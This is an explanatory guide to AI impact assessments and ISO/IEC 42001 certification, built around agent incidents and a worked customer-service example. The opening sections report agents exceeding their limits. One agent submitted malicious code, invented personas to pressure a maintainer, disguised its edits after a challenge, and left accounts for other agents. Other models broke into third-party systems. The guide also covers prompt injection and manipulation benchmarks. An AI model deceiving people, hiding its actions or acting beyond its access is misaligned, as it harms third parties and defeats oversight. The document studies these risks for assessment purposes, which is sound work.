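In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages on GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same exercise.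 Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left.

The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, although strangers received deceptive messages and had to deal with them. The account is AISI's own, but others support parts of it. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with AISI's account of Anthropic's model, reporting unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

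AISI did not anticipate the extent and severity of the behaviour, but Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the disabled filters. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real people better than they explain why one agent invented false identities without being asked. AISI points to a difficult task that errors in the prompt sometimes made harder, but some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Järviniemi and colleagues replicated the exercise in simulation and found similar problems in models from other providers, so a deployer can't avoid the issue just by choosing a different supplier.

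An impact assessment would have recorded the agent's network access as "open internet", which is far more than an agent needs to download a list of tools. It would also have had to list creating accounts and writing to strangers as permitted actions, because open access allows both. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A change procedure that covers only altered settings would have missed this, because the agent became more capable while the setting stayed the same.

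### Anthropic: a connection nobody intended

AISI intended its agents to have internet access, but in four other incidents the access was unintended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes these incidents, which occurred during security exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorized access to third parties' systems. Anthropic has notified everyone affected.

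The root cause is an ordinary mistake, the same kind that gave an OpenAI model limited internet access in September. The mistake is more serious with an agent, which may attack systems outside an exercise if it treats every system it finds as part of it. How far the models should have noticed the difference is a separate question. Anthropic has agreed to let the evaluator METR investigate independently, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

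The relevant entry in the assessment is again network access, but here a written entry would have been wrong. The design documents presumably specified "no internet", and only a live connection test would have found the error.

### Binance: an intruder uses the company's own tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The company published its account five days later. Muncaster (2026) quotes it at length in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

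- **June:** an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team.
- **September:** a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded a "coding assignment" from a fake employer onto a work computer.
- **20 October:** from that computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet engineers.
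- **29 October:** they combined one engineer's computer with a deployment token stolen from the other, and ran a script that started the transfers.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first, partly because Binance had to build new procedures to revoke authorizations. Binance has frozen about $2.85 billion in assets and says it is repaying all customers for their stolen funds. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

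This was mainly a security failure. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were classic techniques and that "none of it required a model". Some press reports gave the AI tool a larger role. Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but according to the article's timeline, they used it nine days earlier to reach two computers.

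The coverage does not describe the tool or what it could do, so outsiders cannot tell which permission mattered. It may have been an agent with access to employees' machines, or something much simpler. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the controls were too weak. The most relevant parts of an assessment cover who can give the tool instructions, how it checks their identity, and what it can do on other people's computers. For the repairs agent, this would include what happens if someone else is typing on a housing officer's computer.

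### What a case can support

One good case is enough to show that a harm is foreseeable. After the Replit incident, an organization can't reasonably say that nobody could have expected an agent to ignore an instruction and delete live data. A case also shows every step from cause to harm, often including one a team would not have thought of, such as later agents picking up abandoned accounts in AISI's exercise.

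Incident reports can't be used to calculate how often agents fail, because the number of uses is unknown. Suppose a database lists ten agents that deleted live data last year. If agents with that kind of access ran ten thousand times, the failure rate was about one in a thousand runs, but if they ran a hundred million times, it was about one in ten million.

The recorded cases are also not a representative sample. Lemkin was posting publicly about the experiment when the agent deleted the database, and AISI is a public body that chose to publish. A small company that lost a customer list and restored it the same afternoon would probably tell nobody. An increase in reports can reflect more harm, more use of agents or just more journalists interested in them.

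Incident databases make cases easier to find, but they inherit these problems and add some of their own. The AI Incident Database collects reports about harm from AI under numbered entries. Its *SaaStr* page links five reports to the Replit deletion, a count that measures press attention rather than severity. *Incident 1633*, its entry on AISI's exercise, dates the start of the behaviour to 26 July, whereas AISI gives 25 July. The difference matters little here, but an assessor who needs an exact fact should take it from the original report.

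Databases also differ on what counts as an AI incident. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an entry in a monitor that uses AI to write its summaries, concerns Coinkite, a Canadian company that used AI tools to review the software in its bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a flaw that thieves later exploited. This is a real limitation of the tools, but human reviewers miss flaws too, and no AI system took the money. Someone who counted this entry, the Binance theft and the Replit deletion as three "AI incidents" would learn almost nothing about agents from the total.

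Hindsight is another difficulty, because it is easy to find the line of an assessment that would have exposed a condition once everyone knows where to look. In September 2026, a careful assessor at Binance might well have recorded that the AI tool could reach engineers' computers and still not imagined a fake job interview. But an assessor doesn't need to predict the whole chain of events. Recording the access and asking whether the tool needed it would have been enough to raise the matter.

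### How much freedom people give agents

Suppliers can observe the many uses in which nothing newsworthy happened, which incident reports leave out. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of such usage. It examined sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and nearly a million tool calls that other companies' agents made through its API. Claude itself did much of the classifying.

In the Claude Code sample, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

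That is plausible, and it is more reassuring than the first figure alone. But someone who interrupts an agent may not have noticed the problem in time. Programmers can undo most of what a coding agent does, whereas a housing officer who interrupts the repairs agent after it has emailed a tenant is too late. The association should not relax approvals because of how programmers behave.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is relevant to the obstacle test in the association's plan, which checks whether the agent asks for help.

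In the broader sample of tool calls, about 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

The last figure does not apply to the repairs agent, though it is reassuring for agents in general. Nearly half the activity in the sample was software engineering, where many calls read a file or run a test. If the repairs agent made six tool calls for each report, and one sent the tenant an email that nobody could take back, about 17% of its actions would be irreversible, roughly 20 times the average.

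A usage study of this kind gives rates because the supplier knows how many uses there were. But the rates cover only one supplier's customers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that people use its agents sensibly. The data record tool calls but not their consequences, so an agent cancelling the wrong order looks the same as a correct cancellation. The study therefore measures how much freedom people grant agents and how often they step in, but gives little evidence of how often anyone comes to harm. Its data are also almost a year old.

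The 2025 AI Agent Index covers many suppliers, but it is based on documents rather than on how agents are used. Researchers from several universities collected public information on 30 agents. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no public information on third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it.

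A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests, and may show the results to customers who ask. The index is most useful for planning. An assessor probably won't be able to fill in the supplier's part of the record from public documents, and so should send the supplier a list of questions weeks before the launch date.

### From evidence to an entry in the assessment

Incident reports and usage records can both inform the MAP 5.1 estimate of likelihood and magnitude, but in different ways. For example, the association might consider the risk that its agent cancels confirmed visits after staff have told it not to change them.

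The Replit case is a reason to include the risk in the assessment. The association can estimate its magnitude from its own diary. If 200 visits are booked for the coming week, up to 200 households could wait in for visits that don't happen, some of them without heating. Anthropic's study suggests that officers will check fewer individual steps as they get used to the agent, which helps in estimating exposure. None of these sources shows how likely the agent is to cancel a visit on any particular day. The association needs to run its own tests to estimate that, or use a setting that makes cancellation impossible without approval, in which case the estimate matters much less.

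An accurate entry keeps evidence from different sources separate. "Foreseeable: yes (Replit, 2025). Worst case: 200 visits. Likelihood: none in 300 test runs" is more useful than "Likelihood: low", because a manager can see that the first part is based on one event and the last on a limited test.

To cover foreseeable misuse, the assessor first has to decide whether a case involved misuse at all. Lemkin was using Replit's agent for its intended purpose, so the deletion is a consequence of intended use. The same is true of AISI's exercise, where the agents were pursuing their assigned task. In the EchoLeak and Binance cases, outsiders turned a tool against its owner. The assessor can record these cases as either misuse or predictable failures, as with a hidden instruction in an invoice.

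The assessor should search for cases by what the agent can do, because product names and sectors are poor search terms. "Agent deleted records", "assistant leaked email" and "agent sent messages to strangers" all describe things the repairs agent could do with its own permissions, while a search for "housing association AI incident" may find nothing. For each result, the assessor can check whether the same condition exists in the association's setup and record the answer, even when it is no.

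### An organization's own logs as a trigger

After launch, the association's best evidence is its own logs, which record how often the agent acts and some of what went wrong. The association should decide before launch which signals would lead it to reopen the impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 does not set such thresholds, and those in the table are examples.

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
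| The agent contacts a service that is not in the environment record | Once | Stop the agent, test the network settings, reassess |
| It closes a report with no approver in the log | Once | Stop the agent, phone the tenant, reassess |
| Contractors send back visits as the wrong trade or flat | 12 in a week | Investigate; reassess unless the cause was a single error |
| Officers reject far fewer proposals than usual | For a month | Have a second person recheck a sample |
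| An officer's account gives instructions at unusual hours | Once | Phone the officer before the agent continues |
| Tenants write about a new subject, such as rent arrears | 5% of emails in a month | Update the intended use and reassess |
| The agent takes twice as many steps between approvals | For a week | Review its permissions and approvals |

A single event should be enough when the harm could be severe or when the event should have been impossible. For common mistakes, the threshold has to allow for chance. If the agent makes 200 bookings a week and gets 3% wrong, the association should expect an average of six wrong bookings a week, but it would see nine or more in roughly one week out of seven even if nothing had changed. Twelve or more would happen by chance only about once a year, so a threshold of 12 would produce few false alarms. However, a modest deterioration, from 3% to 4%,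 could then go unnoticed for months. Checking the monthly total as well would reveal it sooner.

Logs record what the agent did, but often not whether it was right. If the agent sends a plumber to mend a fuse box, the log shows an ordinary booking, and the mistake only comes to light when the plumber arrives. The association therefore has to compare the log with outside signals, such as returned jobs, repeat reports from the same flat and complaints. These signals will miss tenants who find it hard to complain, but phoning a random sample of households each month would reach some of them.

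AISI's incident came to light on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, set off a general security alarm. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing. AISI is now adding tools to monitor exercises while they run. The association can't have someone watch the repairs agent all day, but its software can check each tool call against the environment record and raise an alert at once.

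An organization should also search its old logs when incidents occur elsewhere. AISI had searched about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* appeared. A first search can easily miss something, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, then discovered a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

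The incident rate should be calculated only from transcripts in which an agent could reach the internet, because an agent without that access cannot break into a stranger's system. Anthropic deliberately searched a broader set, so the seemingly very low rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not useful.

Anthropic identified the January incident in August, about seven months later. If the association deletes the full text of its logs after 90 days and keeps only the tool names, investigators in August could still learn that the agent had used an unexpected tool in January, but not what it had sent or whose data was included. Keeping every tenant's emails for longer would create a separate privacy risk. It would be better for the association to copy the full record of any run that sets off an alert, keep that copy until someone has closed the investigation, and delete the rest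 after 90 days as planned.

The June compromise at Binance shows what can happen when an organization responds to an event too narrowly. Replacing the computer and changing the credentials dealt with the device, but the attackers still knew which engineers worked on the wallets. Binance could have reassessed the risk at that point by asking what someone with this knowledge might try next, and which internal tools could reach those engineers' machines. A small event in the repairs mailbox also calls for reassessment. If a fake invoice with hidden instructions arrives and the agent ignores it, the log will record a success, but the association has also learned that somebody is trying to manipulate the agent. That changes the likelihood in its risk assessment.

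## What audits and studies show about assessments in practice

After finishing its impact assessment, the housing association could ask a certification body to audit the management system behind it. The audit would give tenants and partners some outside assurance, but it would examine how the association works, and the auditors might never read the assessment of the repairs agent.

Researchers have published little on how well organizations assess impacts under ISO/IEC 42001. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption "thin" because accredited certification began only in 2024 or 2025. Most of the useful studies concern other schemes, mainly Canada's rules on automated decisions and New York City's law on hiring tools.

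### What a certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organization's management system conforms to the standard within a stated scope. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this means the organization has a documented and audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) notes that the standard does not assign security levels to a system's components, and proposes a separate technical diagnosis alongside each audit finding.

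The scope of a certificate can be hard to interpret. The certificate of the Danish company Auditdata (2026) covers the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", as well as consulting and internal processes. A customer could not tell from this wording whether the certificate includes an AI feature inside a product.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a certificate with a clearer scope. It announced in November 2024 that the certificate covered four named services, including Bedrock, on which customers build their own AI applications. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. A vendor that builds a repairs agent on Bedrock could truthfully mention this certificate, but it covers Amazon's management of Bedrock, not the vendor's agent.

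Loyalty Juggernaut, which sells software for customer loyalty schemes, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that is more relevant to agents. The press release *Loyalty Juggernaut Advances Responsible AI with ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (Thailand Business News, 2026) announces that the British Standards Institution (BSI) certified the management system governing the company's "Agentic Systems portfolio".

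### How auditors check impact assessments

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for audits of AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces much of both standards in its checklist for certification bodies, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

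The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, including its documents and risk assessment. In stage 2, they check whether the organization has implemented the system and follows its own policies and procedures. They interview people, observe activities and read records. For the repairs agent, an auditor could read the impact assessment, then ask a housing officer to show how the approval step works.

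Auditors gather this evidence by "appropriate sampling", but the general standard does not specify how many records to sample. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, four of which have poor impact assessments, and an auditor picks five assessments at random. The sample has about a 57% chance of missing all four. A good auditor would choose the riskier systems first, which improves the odds of finding a poor assessment if the company has identified those systems correctly. The audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling.

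ISO/IEC 42006 has several requirements that matter for agents:

- **Competence.** Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI for at least one. The team must know about impact assessment and be able to trace serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system.
- **Independence.** The certification body cannot advise its client on AI management or carry out the client's internal audits.
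- **Scope.** The body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The client's risk assessment must also cover connections to services outside the scope, which for the repairs agent would include the booking platform.
- **Confidential records.** A client can withhold sensitive material, but the audit cannot go ahead if the body decides that it needs that material.
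- **The certificate.** It must identify the version of the statement of applicability and state that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services.

The scope rule makes it harder for a company to leave an agent outside its management system, but a personnel department with its own separate agent could probably still stay out of scope. The competence rule is also fairly loose, because a year of work on image recognition would count towards it. The association should ask whether anyone on the audit team has examined an agent's permissions before.

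Auditors have to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, which makes it harder to challenge an assessment that leaves out an agent's permissions. A certification body must verify that major nonconformities have been corrected before it issues a certificate, but for minor ones it only has to accept the client's plan to correct them.

A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first two and a recertification audit in the third. Clients must promptly report matters that could affect the management system's ability to meet the standard, such as major changes to its processes. The examples in the general standard do not include launching a new AI system. If the association deployed its agent the week after an audit, almost a year could pass before an outside auditor looked at it.

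Even specialist descriptions of the impact assessment requirement can mislead. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) says it applies to systems with "high potential impact", but Clause 6.1.4 contains no such threshold. An organization that relied on this description could skip assessments that an auditor would expect.

### How many organizations have certificates

Published estimates suggest that a few hundred organizations held certification in 2026. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry compilations that put the number at about 350 by mid-year. In October, a press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026) placed the technology company Aventra Group among "fewer than 400" certificate holders. Both sources are weak, and Aventra benefits from appearing to belong to a small group.

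The true number could be higher, because any count based on IAF CertSearch, the main international database, could miss German certificates. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require certification bodies there to use the database (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*).

The ISO Survey is a better source for an exact figure. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports that the latest edition is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. The survey counts accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025, so it excludes this year's growth. ISO 9001, the quality standard, had 1,611,729 certificates on that date. If the estimate of 350 is roughly right, there are about 4,600 ISO 9001 certificates for each ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

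Accreditation, in which a national body checks the certifiers, is also new. BSI (2025) reports that in November 2025 it became the first certification body that the United Kingdom's accreditation service accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Few certified organizations have therefore been through a full three-year certification cycle.

### What adopters report

The certification firm Schellman wrote one of the more detailed public accounts of an impact assessment, which appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). StackAware, a small company that uses OpenAI's models, covered public policy, the environment and jobs in its assessment.

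Some of StackAware's assessment was a poor fit for the system. The account of it lists criminals mimicking the voices of government officials as a possible effect of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, but Whisper turns speech into text and cannot imitate a voice. The account does not mention a more direct harm, that a transcript could attribute words to someone who never said them. StackAware may have covered this elsewhere, since the account gives only a selection.

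The account also describes how StackAware treated its risks. It required staff to opt out of letting suppliers train on their data where possible, and chose a version of ChatGPT that disables such training. But it accepted the risk that its data could leak to other OpenAI customers, because it lacked the bargaining power to get a separate system. A housing association could easily be in the same position with its agent's vendor. Writing down the reason lets a manager see which risk the organization is taking and why, though it does not reduce the risk.

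It is unclear how much the assessment changed what StackAware did. The company classed "model collapse", the decline of a model trained on AI-generated text, as a risk it had avoided, but only because it did not train models. The account does not describe any use of AI that the company abandoned because of the assessment.

*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes a larger adopter, TVS SCS UK, which was introducing an AI assistant. The company compared ISO/IEC 42001 with its existing management systems and built on its information security processes. This saves work but could carry over a focus on harm to the company, so adopters who do the same should check that the reused forms also cover people outside the organization. Both accounts describe organizations willing to publicize their work, so neither shows what a typical adopter does.

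### Studies of other impact assessments

*A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl et al., 2023) identified 38 assessment schemes among 181 documents. The schemes shared some features but differed in content, structure and how to carry out an assessment. The review compared the schemes themselves and did not examine how well organizations complete them. It also predates ISO/IEC 42005, which may make assessments more alike.

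*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) tested three impact assessment forms in a university class of 38 students. Teams played roles such as product manager and completed a US government form, a Canadian government form or a Microsoft template for an imagined generative AI system. Questionnaires before and after the exercise gave preliminary evidence that completing an assessment could change how participants saw the system's risks. The study also found concerns about the forms, including whether they would help people foresee and reduce harm.

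This is modest evidence that filling in a form makes people think. It does not show that the form would change a decision at work, because the students had no manager to answer to and no launch date or budget at stake.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal institutions to complete impact assessments. An institution answers a questionnaire that gives the system one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring more duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that from level two upwards, the institution must publish the assessment and a peer review before launch. *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

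The Canadian scheme requires institutions to complete the assessment before launch and make it public, while ISO/IEC 42001 leaves both matters open. The scheme also sets the impact levels. But institutions still answer the assessment questions themselves, and an optimistic answer can lead to a lower level.

Published records can still be incomplete. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines the Canadian government's public register of AI systems and argues that it reveals some matters but omits and obscures others. The study looks at human discretion and bureaucratic process as well as the algorithm. The same approach would suit the repairs agent, because an entry that reads "a housing officer approves closures" leaves out how many approvals the officer handles in an hour.

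### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

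*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits in the first six months of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The other employers may still have complied with the law, because an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the legal definition. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer made that decision or ignored its duty. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

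In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Published audits can also be hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, analysed audits under the law and found problems with data reliability and the inclusion of demographic groups. They work for a company that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in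 stricter rules, but their concerns about data are consistent with the other research.

New York's low publication rate should not be applied to ISO/IEC 42001. Employers there had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them, whereas organizations that seek certification volunteer and pay for an audit, so they are probably more diligent than average. The law also concerns a single kind of harm that can be measured with a formula, while an impact assessment has to cover harms as different as a missed gas leak and lost jobs.

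The problem of discretion applies more readily here. If an organization decides which of its systems are in scope, an outsider can't conclude from a missing assessment that there was nothing to assess.

### Self-assessment and accountability

A fair criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that an organization following it sets its own risk criteria, assesses its own systems and does not have to publish the results. If the housing association decided to accept a wrong-booking rate of up to 10%, an auditor could check that it had applied this limit but could not lower it to 3%.

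Defenders can reply that the standard still creates accountability. The organization must keep records, and designated managers must accept the residual risk. An outside auditor examines the system and must check that the organization has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. A manager who has accepted a documented risk cannot easily claim later that they didn't know about it.

The evidence supports part of each argument. StackAware recorded its decision to accept a leak risk, which is the kind of record defenders have in mind. But New York's experience shows that even independent audits and a legal duty to publish may achieve little if organizations can decide that the rules do not apply to them. None of these studies compares harm from AI systems that had an impact assessment with harm from similar systems that did not, so they cannot show whether assessments make people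 safer.

The accountability is also mainly to managers and auditors. The certification body must keep most information about its client confidential, so a tenant would not normally see the audit report. Tenants can complain to the body about a certified association, though few are likely to know this. After a complaint, the body must consider whether the management system is working, and it can audit the association at short notice.

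The association can correct some of these weaknesses itself. It can have someone outside the project review the assessment, and it can publish a summary without the entry codes and security details. It can also keep the first draft. If that draft let the agent delete emails and the final version does not, an auditor can see that the assessment changed a decision.

### European adoption and the EU AI Act

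CEN's approval of ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 made it a European standard, but this does not give organizations a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Under Article 40 of the Act, that presumption comes from harmonised standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A high-risk AI system that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

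*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* confirms that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. The presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act will instead attach to standards that a European committee is drafting for the Act, some of which adapt ISO/IEC texts. A harmonised standard would normally cite a request from the Commission, but the foreword to the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions none. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that certification does not guarantee compliance with the Act. Certification work can still supply useful records, such as risk assessments and logs.

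The Act has its own fundamental rights impact assessment, in Article 27. It differs from the assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 in several ways.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 27 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any organization that claims conformity | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain users of credit and insurance systems |
| Which systems | All AI systems in scope | Most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
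| Timing | Before deployment by inference | Before first use, expressly |
| Subject | Consequences for individuals, groups and societies | Risks of harm to the people the use is likely to affect |
| Who receives it | Interested parties, where appropriate | The market surveillance authority is notified of the results |

Article 27 also requires the organization to describe how long and how often it will use the system, how people will oversee it, and what it will do if a risk materializes, including how people can complain. It can draw on an existing data protection impact assessment for parts of this. Following a harmonised standard would not remove the duty, because the presumption of conformity in Article 40 covers requirements for AI systems and general-purpose models, not this duty on the organizations that use them.

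A similar landlord in the EU would first have to determine whether its repairs agent is high-risk. Annex III does not list ordinary repair bookings, but it does include systems that evaluate emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching emergency services. The landlord would therefore need legal advice if its agent decides which gas reports reach the emergency services.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans on certain uses have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the original timetable, most duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 27, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for Annex III systems until as late as 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until as late as 2 August 2028. An organization should check the amended text of Article 113, which sets the dates, before relying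 on either timetable.

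## A worked assessment of a customer-service agent

This example uses a fictional American retailer of household goods, and all its figures are assumptions. The retailer wants to buy a customer-service agent that would read 40,000 messages a month, look up orders, issue refunds of up to $200 and send replies. The agent's account could open all 900,000 customer records, although each task needs only one.

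### Assumptions and limits

| Input | Assumed value | Where a real retailer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 40,000 a month | Helpdesk records |
| Hostile messages | 1 in 10,000 | Security logs, which miss some |
| Successful attacks, first test | 15 of 300 | Its own test |
| Successful attacks, retest | 0 of 300 | A test with new attacks |
| Refund decisions | 6,000 a month; average claim $60 | Payment records |
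| Agent's wrong decisions | 0.5%; two thirds are refusals | Last month's requests, run again |
| Staff's wrong decisions | 0.8%; half are refusals | The same requests |
| Requests in Spanish | 10% of the total, but 8 of the agent's 20 wrong refusals | The same requests |
| Refusals the agent proposes | 900 a month | The same requests |
| Wrong refusals that reviewers catch | 80% | Planted errors |
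| Wrongly refused customers who complain | 1 in 4 | A telephone survey |
| Messages the agent can finish alone | 20,000 a month; each saves five minutes | A trial |
| Messages that match no verified account | 2,400 a month | Helpdesk records |

Before testing, the retailer sets three limits as its risk criteria under Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001:

- One attack may expose the data of no more than one customer.
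- Attacks may expose no more than one customer a year, calculated from the upper bound of the test result.
- The agent may wrongly refuse no more customers than staff do, either overall or among people who write in Spanish.

None of these numbers comes from the standard, and a retailer that accepted ten exposed customers a year might reach a different decision.

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

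The template in the draft of ISO/IEC 42005 covers misuse last, while the guidance in B.5.3 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition covers it alongside intended use. The second order suits this agent better because misuse affects which permissions the agent should have.

The agent's intended use is to answer questions about orders and returns and to pay refunds that the retailer's policy allows. It must pass to a person any larger claim and any report that a product has hurt someone.

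The most likely misuse is by customers who try to talk the agent into a refund they are not owed. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates such customers in an online shop. In one scenario, the customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the approval that the shop's policy requires. Across six models, the agent failed in 39% of attacks on average. When the customer first made an unrelated, honest request in the same conversation, the average rose to 56%. The retailer's tests should therefore include conversations that begin with an honest request.

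Staff could misuse the agent too, for example by asking it for a former partner's address. Managers could tell it to offer vouchers to customers who are entitled to cash. An assessor can easily leave out this second risk, since they probably work for those managers. The record also includes outsiders who hide instructions to the agent in a photo of a receipt.

### Environment and reachable data

The agent runs in the vendor's cloud under its own account and connects to the helpdesk, the customer database, the payment system and outgoing email. The settings reveal two faults in the refund limit. It exists only in the agent's instructions, and it applies to each payment, so the agent could refund a $600 order in three payments of $200.

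*Beyond Task Success* (2026) notes that the standards leave open "where an approval threshold should be checked" and how to block an unsafe tool call. The retailer moves the limit to the payment system and applies it to the whole order. It also allows refunds only to the original payment method, which blocks the gift-card trick.

The 900,000 records contain names, addresses, orders and past messages. Many belong to people who have not bought anything for years.

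An agent with more access than it needs can cause harm even without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, including handling a refund. None of the simulated users was trying to steal data. Only 15% to 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent and the test setup. Agents that completed a task often read information they did not need or sent it to the wrong person.

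The retailer therefore removes the agent's ability to search the database. Instead, ordinary software attaches one record to each ticket, the helpdesk's file on a customer request, but only after the customer has signed in or entered a code sent to the address on file. The model must not choose the record, because a hostile sender could then name another customer.

This change makes more work for staff, who have to answer the 2,400 messages each month that match no verified account, often because the customer has written from a different address.

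### Affected groups and benefits

Customers are the largest group affected. The records also contain the addresses of gift recipients, who may never have dealt with the retailer. The assessment needs to consider separately the customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses and the 24 people who now answer the messages.

Customers would get replies in minutes, even at night, and most refunds on the same day. The retailer would save about 1,670 hours of work a month, but staff would spend 200 of those hours answering the unmatched messages and another 60 reviewing refusals, a change explained below. That leaves about 1,410 hours, or about ten full-time posts at 140 hours each.

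Cutting the ten posts saves the retailer money but harms the people who hold them. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42005 mentions "unwanted reductions in workforce" among the negative effects of AI. The retailer expects to move six of the ten people to other jobs in the company and dismiss four. The remaining staff will deal with more of the angry and complicated messages.

A staff representative contributing to the assessment points out that the department's target of 30 cases an hour would give reviewers two minutes per refusal, but the plan assumes four. The retailer exempts reviews from the target.

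### Harm from attacks

The retailer receives 480,000 messages a year. If one in 10,000 is an attack, it faces 48 attacks a year. In the first test, 15 of 300 attacks succeed, or 5%. At that rate, about 2.4 attacks would succeed each year, and the chance of at least one success in a given year is about 91%.

| | First design | One record per ticket | The same, after changes and a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
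| Attempts a year | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Success rate | 5% | 5% | At most about 1% |
| Successful attacks a year | 2.4 | 2.4 | At most about 0.48 |
| Customers exposed per attack | Up to 900,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits met | Neither | The first | Both |

The 900,000 is a worst case, since an attacker would need a way to get that much data out. But an attack that exposed only 200 people's data would still be far over the limit.

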